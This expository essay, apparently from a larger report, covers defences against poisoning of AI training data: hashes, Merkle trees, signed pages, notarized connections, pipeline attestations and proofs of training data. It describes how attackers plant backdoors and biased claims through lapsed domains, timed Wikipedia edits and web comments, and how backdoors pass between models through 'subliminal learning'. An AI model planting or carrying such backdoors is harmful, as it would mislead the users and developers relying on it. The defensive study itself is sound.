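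Finally, a counterfeit pack usually harms only the patient who takes it, so a check that stops 99 fakes out of 100 prevents about 99% of the harm. A developer trains one model on all the documents together, and everyone who uses the model is exposed to whatever it has learned. Unlike a pharmacist checking for counterfeit packs, a developer can safely miss a few poisoned documents. But if an attacker plants enough of them, a check that removes 99% may prevent almost none of the harm, because the few hundred that remain can still create a backdoor.

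## Showing that data has not changed since it was collected

Checking one document against its hash is easy, but a pretraining corpus has billions of documents. A hash is usually 32 bytes, so the hashes of a billion documents fill 32 gigabytes, and anyone who wants to check a single document needs a trustworthy copy of that list. The Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle described in 1979, avoids the need for the full list by reducing any number of hashes to one, which the dataset maker can sign and publish.

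### From a billion documents to one signature

The dataset maker first hashes every document. These hashes are the leaves of the tree. A program joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the resulting hashes until only one is left, the root. Moving a comma in one document changes its leaf and every hash on the path above it, including the root.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling give the exact rules in *RFC 9162*, a technical specification for public logs of website certificates:

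leaf = H(0x00 ‖ document)

parent = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes that distinguish leaves from parents. Without these bytes, an attacker could join two hashes from the middle of the tree and pass the result off as a document.

The tree also makes it possible to prove that one document belongs to a dataset without sending the rest. Suppose the apple-tree page is the third of eight documents. The proof consists of the hash of the fourth document, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last four. A checker hashes the page, combines the result with these three in turn, and should arrive at the published root. For N documents, such an inclusion proof takes about log₂ N hashes. For a billion:

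log₂ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 29.9, so 30 hashes × 32 bytes = 960 bytes

Doubling the dataset adds only one hash to the proof, so proving that a document is among the 252.6 billion that Olmo 3 started from would take 38 hashes. A developer who keeps one page in eighty can therefore prove that each kept page came from the original release, as long as they still have it as the crawler stored it. Proving that a document is *not* in the dataset is harder, and with this kind of tree it takes the full list.

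One signature on the root covers the whole dataset. But a dishonest signer could sign two different roots and send them to different customers, so the dataset maker also enters the signed root in an append-only log, like the ledger in Microsoft's 2021 design. The log is a Merkle tree, so when it grows, its operator can prove that the new version contains all of the old one, using at most 31 hashes for a log of a billion entries.

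Laurie and colleagues note that a log does not prevent false entries, but it lets a website's owner discover a certificate that should not have been issued. A dataset maker could watch a log in the same way for roots signed with a stolen key. Laurie and colleagues also warn that a dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different people. This is the split-view problem again, but developers can compare one short root far more easily than whole datasets. Carlini and colleagues recommend similar logs for datasets, so that an intruder who takes over a maintainer's systems cannot secretly send altered data to selected developers.

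Before training, the developer rebuilds the tree from the downloaded files, compares the root with the one in the log, checks the signature, and stops if anything differs. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) built a small version of this check for about 9,600 traffic recordings. Relabeling 48 truck recordings as cars had made a classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. In Dahme's tree, each leaf covers a recording's label as well as its files, so changing one label changes the root and the training program aborts. The check would not catch a label that was already wrong when the annotator entered it.

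All of this depends on a hash function for which nobody can find two files with the same hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, meets that condition, but the older SHA-1 does not, since researchers produced such a pair in 2017. nclarkekb (2022) started a discussion among web-archive developers, *SHA256 or SHA-256?*, in which another participant noted in 2023 that Common Crawl was using SHA-1 for its records. Attackers still cannot feasibly match the SHA-1 hash of somebody else's page, but they could write a harmless page and a poisoned one that share a hash. A dataset maker would therefore do better to compute new SHA-256 hashes than to reuse the archive's SHA-1 hashes.

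### Hashes on a list of web addresses

Carlini and colleagues proposed defending against split-view poisoning by publishing a hash with each URL. The maintainer of an image list hashes each image when first collecting it, and the download program later discards any image whose hash does not match. The new owner of a lapsed domain can then make an image drop out of the dataset but cannot replace it.

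Pictures also change for harmless reasons, such as when websites resize, crop or recompress them. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a list of captioned pictures, from a 2018 download, and they downloaded the pictures again from the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but 1.8 million of those (62%) no longer matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the hashes would have kept only 1.1 million pictures, a third of the dataset, and apparently would have blocked no attacks, since the team searched for attacks and found none.

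About nine months after LAION-400M's release, 183 million of its pictures had changed, according to a program that compares what pictures show instead of their exact bytes.

A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture is resized, would avoid most of these failures, and COYO-700M includes such hashes. But attackers can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues do not consider this a real defense. They conclude that protecting such lists without losing so much good data will require new ideas.

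Publishing hashes also doesn't help if nobody checks them. Before the researchers raised the problem, only two of the ten datasets they studied, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with exact hashes of their pictures. Of the six most popular download scripts for each of these two datasets, only one could verify the hashes, and the PubFig script did so only if the user ran a separate program.

Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, and the maintainers of six then added SHA-256 hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M, its larger successor Conceptual 12M, and four from LAION. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had observed. However, three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes.

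Hashes also cannot reveal changes made before they were computed. Nobody had saved the original LAION-400M images, according to the paper, so the dataset's hashes were probably computed from a later download. If an attacker had replaced an image before that download, the replacement would now have a valid hash.

### Keeping the pages instead of listing them

A dataset maker can avoid these failures by distributing the content itself, as Common Crawl does. Many publish lists instead, because copies are expensive to store and can raise privacy and copyright problems.

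An archive removes the risk of split-view poisoning through the live site, but the developer has to trust the archive. Its staff or an intruder could alter a stored page or send different files to different people. Publishing a signed root somewhere outside the archive's control greatly reduces that risk, because files changed after publication would no longer match the root.

| What the dataset maker publishes | If the live page changes later | Whom the developer has to trust |
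|---|---|---|
| Addresses only | Developer receives the new content | Every site's current owner |
| Addresses and hashes | Check fails and the developer loses the item | Whoever computed the hashes |
| Archived copies | No effect | The archive, for as long as it holds the data |
| Archived copies, with a signed root in an outside log | No effect | The archive, until it publishes the root |

In April 2025, Common Crawl (2025) described a plan of this kind. It intended to work with Constellation Network, a blockchain company, to publish hashes of its crawls on a blockchain, a log that many computers maintain jointly, and it expected to finish later that year. Any append-only log that the archive cannot rewrite would also work, because the protection comes mainly from keeping the hashes outside the archive's control.

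The dataset maker also has to hash the right thing. For *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (2023), Aturban, Klein and colleagues opened each of 16,627 archived pages from 17 public archives in a browser 39 times over 442 days, and hashed everything that loaded, including images and style sheets. Although archived pages are supposed to stay fixed, 88.45% of them produced more than one hash, and about one in six of those produced a different hash every time.

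This can happen without tampering. Archives rebuild a page each time somebody views it, adding banners, rewriting links and fetching whichever saved copy of a picture is closest in date. Scripts on the page may also run differently each time. The stored file can stay the same, but Aturban and colleagues note that most archives do not let outsiders download it. Common Crawl does, so makers of training data can hash the stored file and ignore how the page looks in a browser.

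### Shuffling and delaying snapshots

Since hashes do not stop frontrunning, Carlini and colleagues suggest making attackers keep their edits online for longer.

One method is to copy Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker cannot predict when the copying program will reach a particular article. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism on English Wikipedia. The program therefore has about a 2.5/24, or 10%, chance of copying an article before editors undo a malicious edit, so roughly 90% of poisoning attempts would fail.

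The 10% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of articles even with the current, predictable order. Their estimate was deliberately cautious about how well an attacker could time the edits, so the comparison does not mean that shuffling would make things worse. But it suggests that shuffling alone would leave much of the problem in place, especially if attackers use new accounts to repeat edits that volunteers have undone.

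Delaying a snapshot's release looks better. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections made in the meantime. Volunteers undo most bad edits within a day, so the released snapshot would contain about a fifth as many bad edits as one held for only five minutes. Wikipedia would have to accept corrections only from trusted editors, or attackers could use the same process to delete good text.

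Both methods work less well for articles with little activity and for languages with few volunteers. Neither protects against an edit that looks correct to human readers. Carlini and colleagues reported the weakness and their suggestions to the Wikimedia Foundation's researchers, who acknowledged the problem.

### Hashing at the speed of training

A developer who checks data only once, on arrival, will miss a later change by an insider. Checking it again before every use is safer but slower. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moved these checks to GPUs, the graphics processors that train most models, so that a program can check data as it loads.

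Conventional hashing processes a file in order, with each step depending on the result of the one before. For GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, this took up to 26 seconds. A Merkle tree lets a GPU's thousands of small processors hash different blocks at once, and Sentry hashed the same model this way up to 269 times as fast as a conventional processor. Gan and Ghodsi don't report the rate in gigabytes per second, but if the 26 seconds and the speedup refer to the same hash function, it was about 90 gigabytes per second for data already in the GPU's memory.

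Training programs shuffle datasets, and an ordinary hash depends on the order of the data. Stokes and colleagues had planned to hash data in batches, which required a separate set of hashes for every batch size a developer might try. Sentry instead uses a lattice hash, which converts each item into a row of numbers and adds the rows, so the sum is the same in any order. The program keeps a running total for each supplier and compares it at the end with the total the supplier signed.

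| | 50,000 small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 40,000 short texts (Hellaswag) |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup of the whole loading process | up to 27 times | up to 10 times |
| Share of loading time spent on checks, conventional processor | 41% | 76% |
| Share of loading time spent on checks, Sentry | 13% | 5% |
| Extra storage for hashes | 6.5% | 5% |

The running total is complete only after the last item has gone through, so if training takes place during the same pass, a mismatch appears after the model has already learned from the altered data. For an expensive pretraining run, it would be safer to finish the check before training.

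Text corpora may not need Sentry's speed. A billion documents of 5 kilobytes each come to 5 terabytes. At the conventional processor's rate for GPT2-XL, about a third of a gigabyte per second, hashing them would take a little over four hours, and a developer could divide the work among many machines. Slow hashing is therefore a poor reason not to check pretraining text. Sentry is more useful for pictures, video and repeated checks of large models.

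### The 2025 government guidance

In May 2025, NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and their foreign partners published a joint guide that recommends most of these measures. Under the guide, dataset makers should attach a hash to every raw item on a list, and developers should discard any item that doesn't match its hash. Dataset makers should also periodically download the listed items again and remove or flag any that have changed. For a list as old as Conceptual Captions 3M, that would mean reviewing well over a million pictures.

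The agencies want dataset makers to sign the original data, and anyone who later revises it to sign the revision. Each lasting change should be added to the database as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. Before a training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate and, if verification fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

They also recommend signatures that can withstand quantum computers. Dahme explains that somebody with a powerful enough quantum computer could work out an old signing key and forge manifests for past datasets, which matters for records that people may consult a decade later. An append-only log also gives some protection, because a manifest forged in 2040 would be missing from copies of the log made in 2026.

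This advice suits a hospital or a defense contractor that trains on its own records. The agencies offer much less for web crawls. They suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, such as a picture with the same caption everywhere. That could work for well-known pictures, but most of what makes the web useful for pretraining appears in few places. The test would reject the gardener's advice on apple trees, and an attacker might pass it by posting the same sentence on hundreds of sites. The agencies add that an organisation that cannot check crawled data itself should not use it until some kind of "trust infrastructure" exists.

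The guide also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but five months later Souly and colleagues reported a gibberish backdoor that dilution did not stop.

### A valid hash on a poisoned page

The guide treats web crawls separately because they have "no original curated views" to which anyone could attach hashes. A crawler can hash a page as it arrives, but there is no earlier version that someone has examined and found clean, so the first hash simply matches whatever was on the page that day.

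If the collected data includes a planted comment under the gardener's advice, the hash will detect changes to the comment just as it detects changes to the advice. If another organisation later finds the comment, deletes it and offers developers a cleaned copy, that copy will fail the check and the poisoned one will pass until the dataset maker signs a new root.

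## Showing who published a page

A hash can show that a page has not changed since the crawler saved it. But a developer usually has only the crawler operator's word that the page came from the web address stored with it, which is weak evidence for judging documents by their source.

Most of the available methods identify only the domain a page came from. If a regional newspaper publishes a reporter's article and a reader posts a comment below it, these methods can identify the newspaper's domain, but not who owns that domain now, who wrote the article, or who wrote the comment.

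### Why a secure connection leaves no proof

The crawler probably fetches the page over HTTPS, which encrypts the connection. Itdaily's *Chrome to Default to HTTPS in 2026* (2025) puts the share of Chrome browsing that uses HTTPS at 95 to 99%.

HTTPS relies on a protocol called TLS. When the crawler connects, the newspaper's server presents a certificate in which a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to the newspaper's domain. The server then proves that it holds the matching private key, so the crawler knows which domain it has reached. The two computers also agree on shared secret keys, which the server uses to attach a short code to each piece of data. The crawler recomputes each code to check that nobody altered the page on the way.

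Because the crawler holds the same keys, it could compute a valid code for any text, so a saved record of the connection proves nothing to anyone else. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019) point out in *DECO* that TLS in general doesn't let users prove to a third party that data came from a particular website. *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), a post by TLSNotary, a project that works on this problem, compares such a record to a screenshot, which anyone could have edited.

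A developer that runs its own crawler needs no further proof of where a page came from, at least for its own purposes, but one that downloads Common Crawl's archive has to trust that Common Crawl recorded the addresses honestly. Independent proof can't be added later, because a witness has to take part while the connection is open, so most of the pages collected since 2008 will never have it.

### Pages signed by the publisher

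The most direct solution is for the newspaper to sign the page. *Signed HTTP Exchanges* (Yasskin, 2020), a draft standard written at Google, describes how a publisher can sign a page's address, its technical headers and, through a hash in those headers, its content. Anyone can then check a copy from any source and confirm that the holder of a key certified for the page's domain signed exactly this page.

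Google's main purpose was speed. Google Search can load a signed page in advance from its own cache, and the browser will still show the newspaper's address. *Signed Exchanges (SXGs)*, by Hempenius and Mullins, recommends that servers send the signed version to crawlers that ask for it and the ordinary version to browsers. This would suit dataset makers well, since their crawlers could ask for the signed version.

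The short lifetimes are less suitable for developers, who may train on a page years later. A signature is valid for at most seven days, and the special certificate behind it for at most 90. A developer could still check an old signature mathematically, but would also need evidence that it was made while the certificate was valid. The date in the signature is not enough, since a signer can enter any date. An archive could provide that evidence by saving the certificate with the page and promptly entering the page's hash in an outside log.

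Certificate authorities also make mistakes. If one gives an attacker a certificate for the newspaper's domain, the newspaper can find it in the public certificate logs and have it revoked. But the attacker's signatures could work for 16 days, by Yasskin's estimate, and Common Crawl completes a monthly crawl in less time than that.

Signed exchanges now have little support. The draft expired in January 2021, and Hempenius and Mullins list only browsers built on Google's Chromium software as able to read them. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many site owners, disabled its signed exchange feature in October 2025 and declared it at end of life in June 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026). A publisher can still set up signing without Cloudflare, but it needs the special certificate and a domain record authorizing it. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found only 53,130 sites with any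 record of that general type.

### Connections with a witness

A lab of the Ethereum Foundation develops TLSNotary, which requires nothing from the newspaper. A second party, called a notary, joins the crawler's side of the connection. In the original mode, the crawler and the notary do the secret calculations together, so the crawler never has sole access to the key it would need to forge a page. The server handles the connection like any other. Afterward, the notary signs a statement that a genuine connection to the newspaper's domain took place, with short codes that tie the statement to the data exchanged.

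Anyone can check the notary's signature later, but the signature is only as trustworthy as the notary. A crawler operator and a notary could collude to invent the whole session, so Common Crawl would gain nothing by acting as its own notary. TLSNotary suggests getting separate statements from several independent notaries and accepting a result only if enough of them agree. This could be awkward for a news page, because a new reader comment may change the page between visits.

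The original mode is slow. In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), fetching a 2-kilobyte response took 3.6 to 14.5 seconds, depending on the network, and the crawler's side had to upload about 30 megabytes per fetch. A newer proxy mode, in which the notary connects to the server itself and relays the encrypted data, took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds. But servers may block a notary that connects from a data center, and TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode* acknowledges that an attacker can fool the notary by diverting its connection to an impostor server.

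Larger pages don't have to take longer to prove. Part of the usual time goes to hiding private data, such as an account number on a bank's page, and a public news article contains no private data. TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) reports that when the whole response can be shown, the time stays almost the same for responses from 1 to 51 kilobytes.

These figures allow a rough estimate for a monthly crawl of 2.14 billion pages, with one session per page and two weeks to finish:

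| Mode | Time per page | Sessions running at once | Data uploaded to notaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 seconds | about 6,400 | about 64 petabytes |
| Proxy | 1.0 second | about 1,800 | little beyond the traffic itself |

The proxy mode looks manageable for a large crawler operator, though nobody appears to have tried it at this scale. The original mode looks like it takes far too many resources to use on more than a small selection of pages.

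The software is also unfinished. TLSNotary has released its first beta, and PSE's roadmap, *TLSNotary*, schedules version 1.0 for the second half of 2026. The protocol works with TLS 1.2, which most servers still accept, but the lab has paused work on support for the newer TLS 1.3. One prominent user of this kind of proof, the payment service Peer, has switched to a sealed area of a computer chip that certifies what it received. The switch cut the time for a check from about thirty seconds to under one, but anyone relying on the result now has to trust the chip and its vendor.

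### Records attached to the text

The third method attaches the evidence to the content instead of the connection. C2PA, an industry coalition, publishes a standard for Content Credentials, which are signed manifests that describe how a file was made or edited. They are best known for their use in photographs and video.

According to Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to the standard, the signature on a manifest often comes from the vendor whose software or hardware produced it. Including a reporter's name therefore requires a separate identity assertion, in which the reporter proves control of a digital identity and states a role, such as author. Checking the manifest shows that these statements belong to the file and that neither the statements nor the file has changed since signing.

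C2PA's support for text is recent. The guidance for version 2.2, from May 2025, still cited text as a format that could not hold a manifest, so publishers had to store the manifest elsewhere. Version 2.4 gives them three ways to attach one. They can encode the manifest as invisible characters at the end of the text, put it or a link to it in a comment block within the file, or refer to it from a tag in a web page's code. Encypher, a company that sells related services, includes all three in its free library, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*.

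A manifest for the whole web page also covers the comments in the page's code, so each new comment breaks the match until the newspaper signs again. The newspaper could instead sign only the article, using invisible characters that Encypher designed to survive copying and pasting. A developer would have to check the manifest before processing the text, because extraction normally discards tags, cleaning may delete invisible characters, and even a small change to the wording would make the check fail.

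### Four identities on one news page

| Evidence | Domain | Present owner | Article's author | Comment's author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS connection | Yes, but only to the crawler | No | No | No |
| Signed exchange | Yes | No, only that the signer held a key for the domain | No | No |
| Notarized connection | Yes, if the notary is honest | No | No | No |
| C2PA manifest | Only if the signed record names it | Only if an identity assertion names the owner | Only if an identity assertion names the author | Only if the commenter signs separately |

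An ordinary certificate shows only that somebody controlled the domain when the certificate authority issued it. If a newspaper closes and a stranger buys its domain, the stranger can obtain a new certificate and produce valid signatures.

The reporter's byline is also just part of the text, and the reporter has not signed anything. Yasskin's draft states that it "deals with publishers rather than authors". A signed exchange proves that the article came from the newspaper's domain with that byline, and a reader who trusts the newspaper will reasonably believe it.

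The comment is the hardest case. The newspaper may know which account posted it, but neither a signed exchange nor a notary's statement identifies that account. Both still cover the comment's text, so a planted comment comes with valid evidence that it came from a respectable newspaper. Developers who relaxed their filters for signed pages would make this attack easier. A signature on the article alone is more useful, because a developer could keep the signed text and drop the comment thread without knowing who wrote the comments.

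### Licenses for publishers

All these methods can identify a source, but they don't show whether it should be trusted. Medicine tracing starts by establishing which sellers to trust, since a US pharmacy may buy only from licensed wholesalers. But on the web, an attacker can get a domain certificate as easily as a newspaper can.

Developers could close this gap with a list of approved publishers. The main argument for a list is that an attacker may need very few documents. With a list, the attacker would have to get every site carrying those documents approved or break into sites that already were. Reviewers cannot read billions of documents, but they could examine several thousand publishers, ask how each one handles visitors' posts, and remove any that proved careless. An established newspaper would have reason to be careful, since it could lose its reputation and perhaps licensing income.

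Medicine regulators, however, have a much clearer idea of what they are approving than anyone approving publishers would. An inspector can check whether a wholesaler stores medicine properly and keeps its records, but no inspection can establish that training a language model on a publisher's articles will be harmless. Text that favours one company over its rival, like the text Graf and colleagues planted, is usually legal, and approved publishers print plenty of it.

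The list would leave developers without most of the web's text, and it would shut out many people who have done nothing wrong. Whoever kept it would start with large organisations that have lawyers and technical staff, and might never add the gardener with the page on apple trees.

Anonymous writers would be even worse off. Someone who writes about corruption at work or living with a stigmatized illness may have good reason not to tell a list keeper their name. Signing a page doesn't require a name, though. Yasskin's draft also allows signatures made with a bare key that no authority has certified, so a blogger could use one key for ten years to show that the same key holder was still publishing. A developer could then judge a pseudonymous writer by past work, although a patient attacker could build up a good record too.

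Even without a list, signatures reduce privacy. With ordinary HTTPS, a publisher can take down a page and later dispute claims about what it said, but a signed copy remains convincing for as long as anyone keeps it. Yasskin warns publishers against signing everything automatically, because they may sign a page meant for one logged-in user. Requiring commenters to sign would be far more intrusive, since it could tie years of casual remarks to one person.

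It also matters who would control the list. Browser makers and standards bodies argued over a related issue with signed exchanges. The Register's *Mozilla returns crypto-signed website packaging spec to sender* (2019) reported Mozilla's concern that the technology could give search engines and social networks more power. Mozilla concluded in a position paper that deployment would not be good for the web until more was known about its effects. *Web of Small Pieces Loosely Joined*, from the web standards body W3C, asked whether separating pages from their servers would bring new freedom or "new coercion toward consolidated solutions". A shared list of approved publishers would make that concern more serious. If a government kept the list, it would come close to licensing the press, at least for readers who get their news through AI. If developers kept it, they could favour publishers they had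 business deals with.

Separate lists would be less dangerous than a shared one, because a site that one developer rejected could still reach another's model. A developer could also use its list to set limits instead of excluding every unlisted site. For example, it could take any number of articles from an approved newspaper but no more than five pages from an unknown domain. An attacker who needed 250 documents would then need 50 domains, which would be inconvenient but wouldn't cost much. The limit would be even less effective against someone who posts comments on hundreds of other people's sites.

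## Recording what happens between collection and the trained model

A hash and a signature protect a page only until the dataset maker starts to process it. The dataset maker's programs then cut the text, discard most documents and shuffle the rest. An insider could insert poison at any of these steps without changing the source records. To rule that out, someone outside the organisation must be able to repeat each step, or at least check it.

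### Steps an outsider can repeat

Extraction is the easiest step to check. The same version of an extraction program should produce the same text from the same archived page. According to Graf and colleagues, Dolma 3's makers used Resiliparse, a public tool. An auditor who knows the version and settings can therefore run it on the archived apple-tree page and compare the output's hash with the recorded one.

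Random checks are much more useful when done by a program than by human reviewers, because the program only has to detect a mismatch, not identify poison. An auditor would still need to sample about 38 million documents to have a good chance of catching one of 250 replaced documents in Olmo 3's mix, but that is a tiny fraction of the pages the dataset maker has already extracted once.

Extraction also destroys useful evidence. A web page's code often shows which text is the article and which is a visitor's comment, but the extracted text runs them together. Graf and colleagues suggest extraction tools that handle comments separately. A tool that kept the comments could at least record where they begin and end, so that later steps could treat them as less trustworthy.

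An outsider can repeat the filtering too, given the exact rules and classifiers. The English filter in Dolma 3, for example, keeps a document only if a classifier gives it a more than 65% probability of being English and it contains at least two very common English words. The quality threshold depends on the document's topic, which another classifier assigns, so the record must include the hashes of all these classifiers. It should also list what the filters removed. Otherwise an insider could delete every page critical of some company, and the records of the remaining pages would still be correct.

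Mixing the data and ordering the batches (the groups of texts used for each update of the model's parameters) involve random choices. A computer generates these choices from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the seed and the program can reproduce them. The order can matter for security because further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. An insider who moved poisoned documents to the end of the run would probably leave a stronger one.

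| Step | Record an outsider needs | How far a check can go |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Program version and settings, hashes of page and text | Repeat for any single page |
| Filtering | Rules, thresholds, hashes of classifiers, list of removed documents | Repeat for any single document |
| Deduplication | Matching rule, removed copies in each group | Inspect single groups, or repeat with the whole collection |
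| Rewriting by a model | Hashes of source and result, model, full prompt, settings | Compare the two texts, but rarely reproduce the result |
| Mixing | How often each document appears, seed | Repeat in full |
| Batch order | Seed, program that fills the batches | Repeat in full |

### Where a document stops having one source

An auditor can't check deduplication one document at a time, because whether a document is kept depends on all the others. For Olmo 3, repeating deduplication would require all 38.8 billion documents that remained after filtering. A smaller record would list, for each document kept, the addresses and hashes of the copies removed. An auditor could then pick a few kept documents and check that each was near-identical to its removed copies.

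Without such a list, a news agency story that appeared on 300 newspaper sites keeps only the address of the copy that survived deduplication. The same happens to a poisoned text posted on 300 sites. Olmo 3's rule of keeping the most recently crawled version makes this worse. If a visitor planted a comment on the apple-tree page shortly before the fourth crawl, the rule would keep the version with the comment and discard the three clean ones. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing crawls of the same page and treating new visitor text as riskier, which is much easier if the record still points to the older versions. Olmo 3's last deduplication pass also cut repeated passages out of documents, so some documents in the corpus match no published page.

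Rewriting breaks the link more thoroughly. Some developers have a language model rephrase messy web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which produces text with a new hash that no publisher has signed. Graf and colleagues tested how well poison survives this by planting four kinds of text in roughly 260 to 310 documents each and having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the documents paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. All the documents had passed the quality filters.

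| Planted text | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the preceding text after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | 70.0% for the answers, 6.7% for the trigger |
| Claims that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the conspicuous poison and usually separated a harmful answer from its trigger, which should prevent that backdoor from forming. But about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. These may be less effective than the originals, since only about half kept the question-and-answer layout that helped such claims persist through instruction tuning in the team's largest model. The test covered only one rewriting model and one prompt.

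A planted claim can thus reach a model in sentences that appear on no web page. Searching the corpus for the original comment, or for its hash, would find nothing. The dataset maker can preserve the link to the source by storing its hash with each rewritten text. But an auditor would rarely get the same words by running the rewriting model again, because language models usually choose words partly at random and companies retire old versions. The auditor would have to judge whether the rewritten text is a fair paraphrase of the source. If a model combined twenty pages into one article, the record could list all twenty, but it might be impossible to tell which page a particular sentence came from.

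### Why the record should name the model that wrote a text

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the setup in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and use the rest to fine-tune (further train) a "student", a second copy of the same model. The student is then often much more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

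The effect may come partly from how often the teacher picks each number. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In models with 160 million parameters, 40 to 92% of the effect remained, compared with 5 to 36% in larger models of another family.

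More worrying traits can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a backdoor by training it to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, including the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens. Although this data contained neither the trigger nor the behavior, the student acquired the backdoor, answering in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name.

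Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect when they trained all the parameters of a small model, and even between models with different architectures.

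But the effect was much weaker between different models. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When their architectures differed, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. These experiments also involved fine-tuning existing models, so they do not show how much a modest share of machine-written text would affect a model during pretraining.

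Even so, these results are a strong reason to record which model produced a text. Neither a reviewer reading the numbers nor a filter searching for mentions of cats would find anything wrong with them. If a developer later learns that a particular model had a backdoor, they could use the record to find everything that model contributed. The record also has to include the model's instructions, because the cat-loving teacher was an ordinary model with an unusual system prompt, and its name and hash would not have raised suspicion.

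A record of authorship can still miss some of this influence. Tang and colleagues also passed on preferences by having the student write the training text while the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next word. An accurate record would name the student as the author, so developers who train this way need to record the teacher as well. A dataset maker also cannot record the author of machine-written text on the web if the publisher never disclosed it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a planted preference could survive paraphrasing by another model, and recommends combining provenance with audits of both the dataset and the trained model.

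### Signed statements about each step

Software companies already sign statements about how they built a program. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose the same for language models. Such a statement, called an attestation, would list:

- the datasets, with their versions, hashes and sampling rules
- the training code and its configuration
- the software environment
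- settings such as batch size and random seeds
- the type of hardware
- start and end times, a checksum of the logs, and the hashes of the resulting files

The organisation formats these claims with in-toto, a standard for such statements, and signs them with Sigstore, an open-source signing system. Because the signed statement contains the file's hash, nobody can attach it to a different file. Before the file enters a trusted system, a program that Tan and colleagues call a promotion gate checks the statement and allows, quarantines or blocks the file. In their example, a team downloads a model that has no signer and comes in a format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing.

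A dataset maker could issue one statement for each step in building a corpus. Each step's input hash would have to match the previous step's output hash, so edits between steps would be detectable.

But the signature shows only who made the claims. An insider who runs the filtering job can add documents during it and sign a statement that omits them, and only someone who repeats the step would notice. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that the gate cannot reliably detect subtle backdoors, and that the value of provenance depends on how many organisations supply it. Their position paper has a plan for testing the gate but no results yet.

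### Showing that a model trained on the declared data and nothing else

Even a perfect record of a corpus doesn't show that a particular model trained on it, or that the developer used no other data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, a 2023 proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, gives the example of a developer who first trains on privately collected pages and then on the trust's data.

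The usual definition of a "proof of training data" comes from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). A developer gives a verifier a dataset and a finished model, and the verifier should almost always accept if the model was trained on that dataset and almost always reject if it was trained on a different one. Repeating the whole training run to check would be far too expensive, and small hardware differences would change the resulting model slightly anyway.

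Their method uses the fact that a model temporarily does better on text it has just seen. The developer saves copies of the model throughout training and gives them to the verifier along with the data and code. For a document *d* and a saved copy *W*, the verifier calculates

memorization(d, W) = average error on unseen text − error on d

This number should rise sharply in the first copy of the model saved after it trained on the document. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped that document or fabricated the copy. The verifier can also rerun a few suspicious stretches of training. In tests on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, the checks added as little as 1.3% to the computation required. However, the developer had to fix the data order and starting seed in advance and show the verifier everything.

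Choi and colleagues say that a check that uses a practical amount of compute will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few items. This is a serious limitation for detecting poisoning, because a model that has memorized every declared document may also have been trained on 250 undeclared ones.

### Recording every update

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a program that records every update to the model. It takes a compact fingerprint of the model's parameters before and after each update, signs both fingerprints together with a hash of the batch, and adds the signed record to a chain. The fingerprint after one update has to match the fingerprint before the next, so a developer cannot insert an extra update unnoticed. The verifier also knows the model's starting state, which rules out earlier training on private pages.

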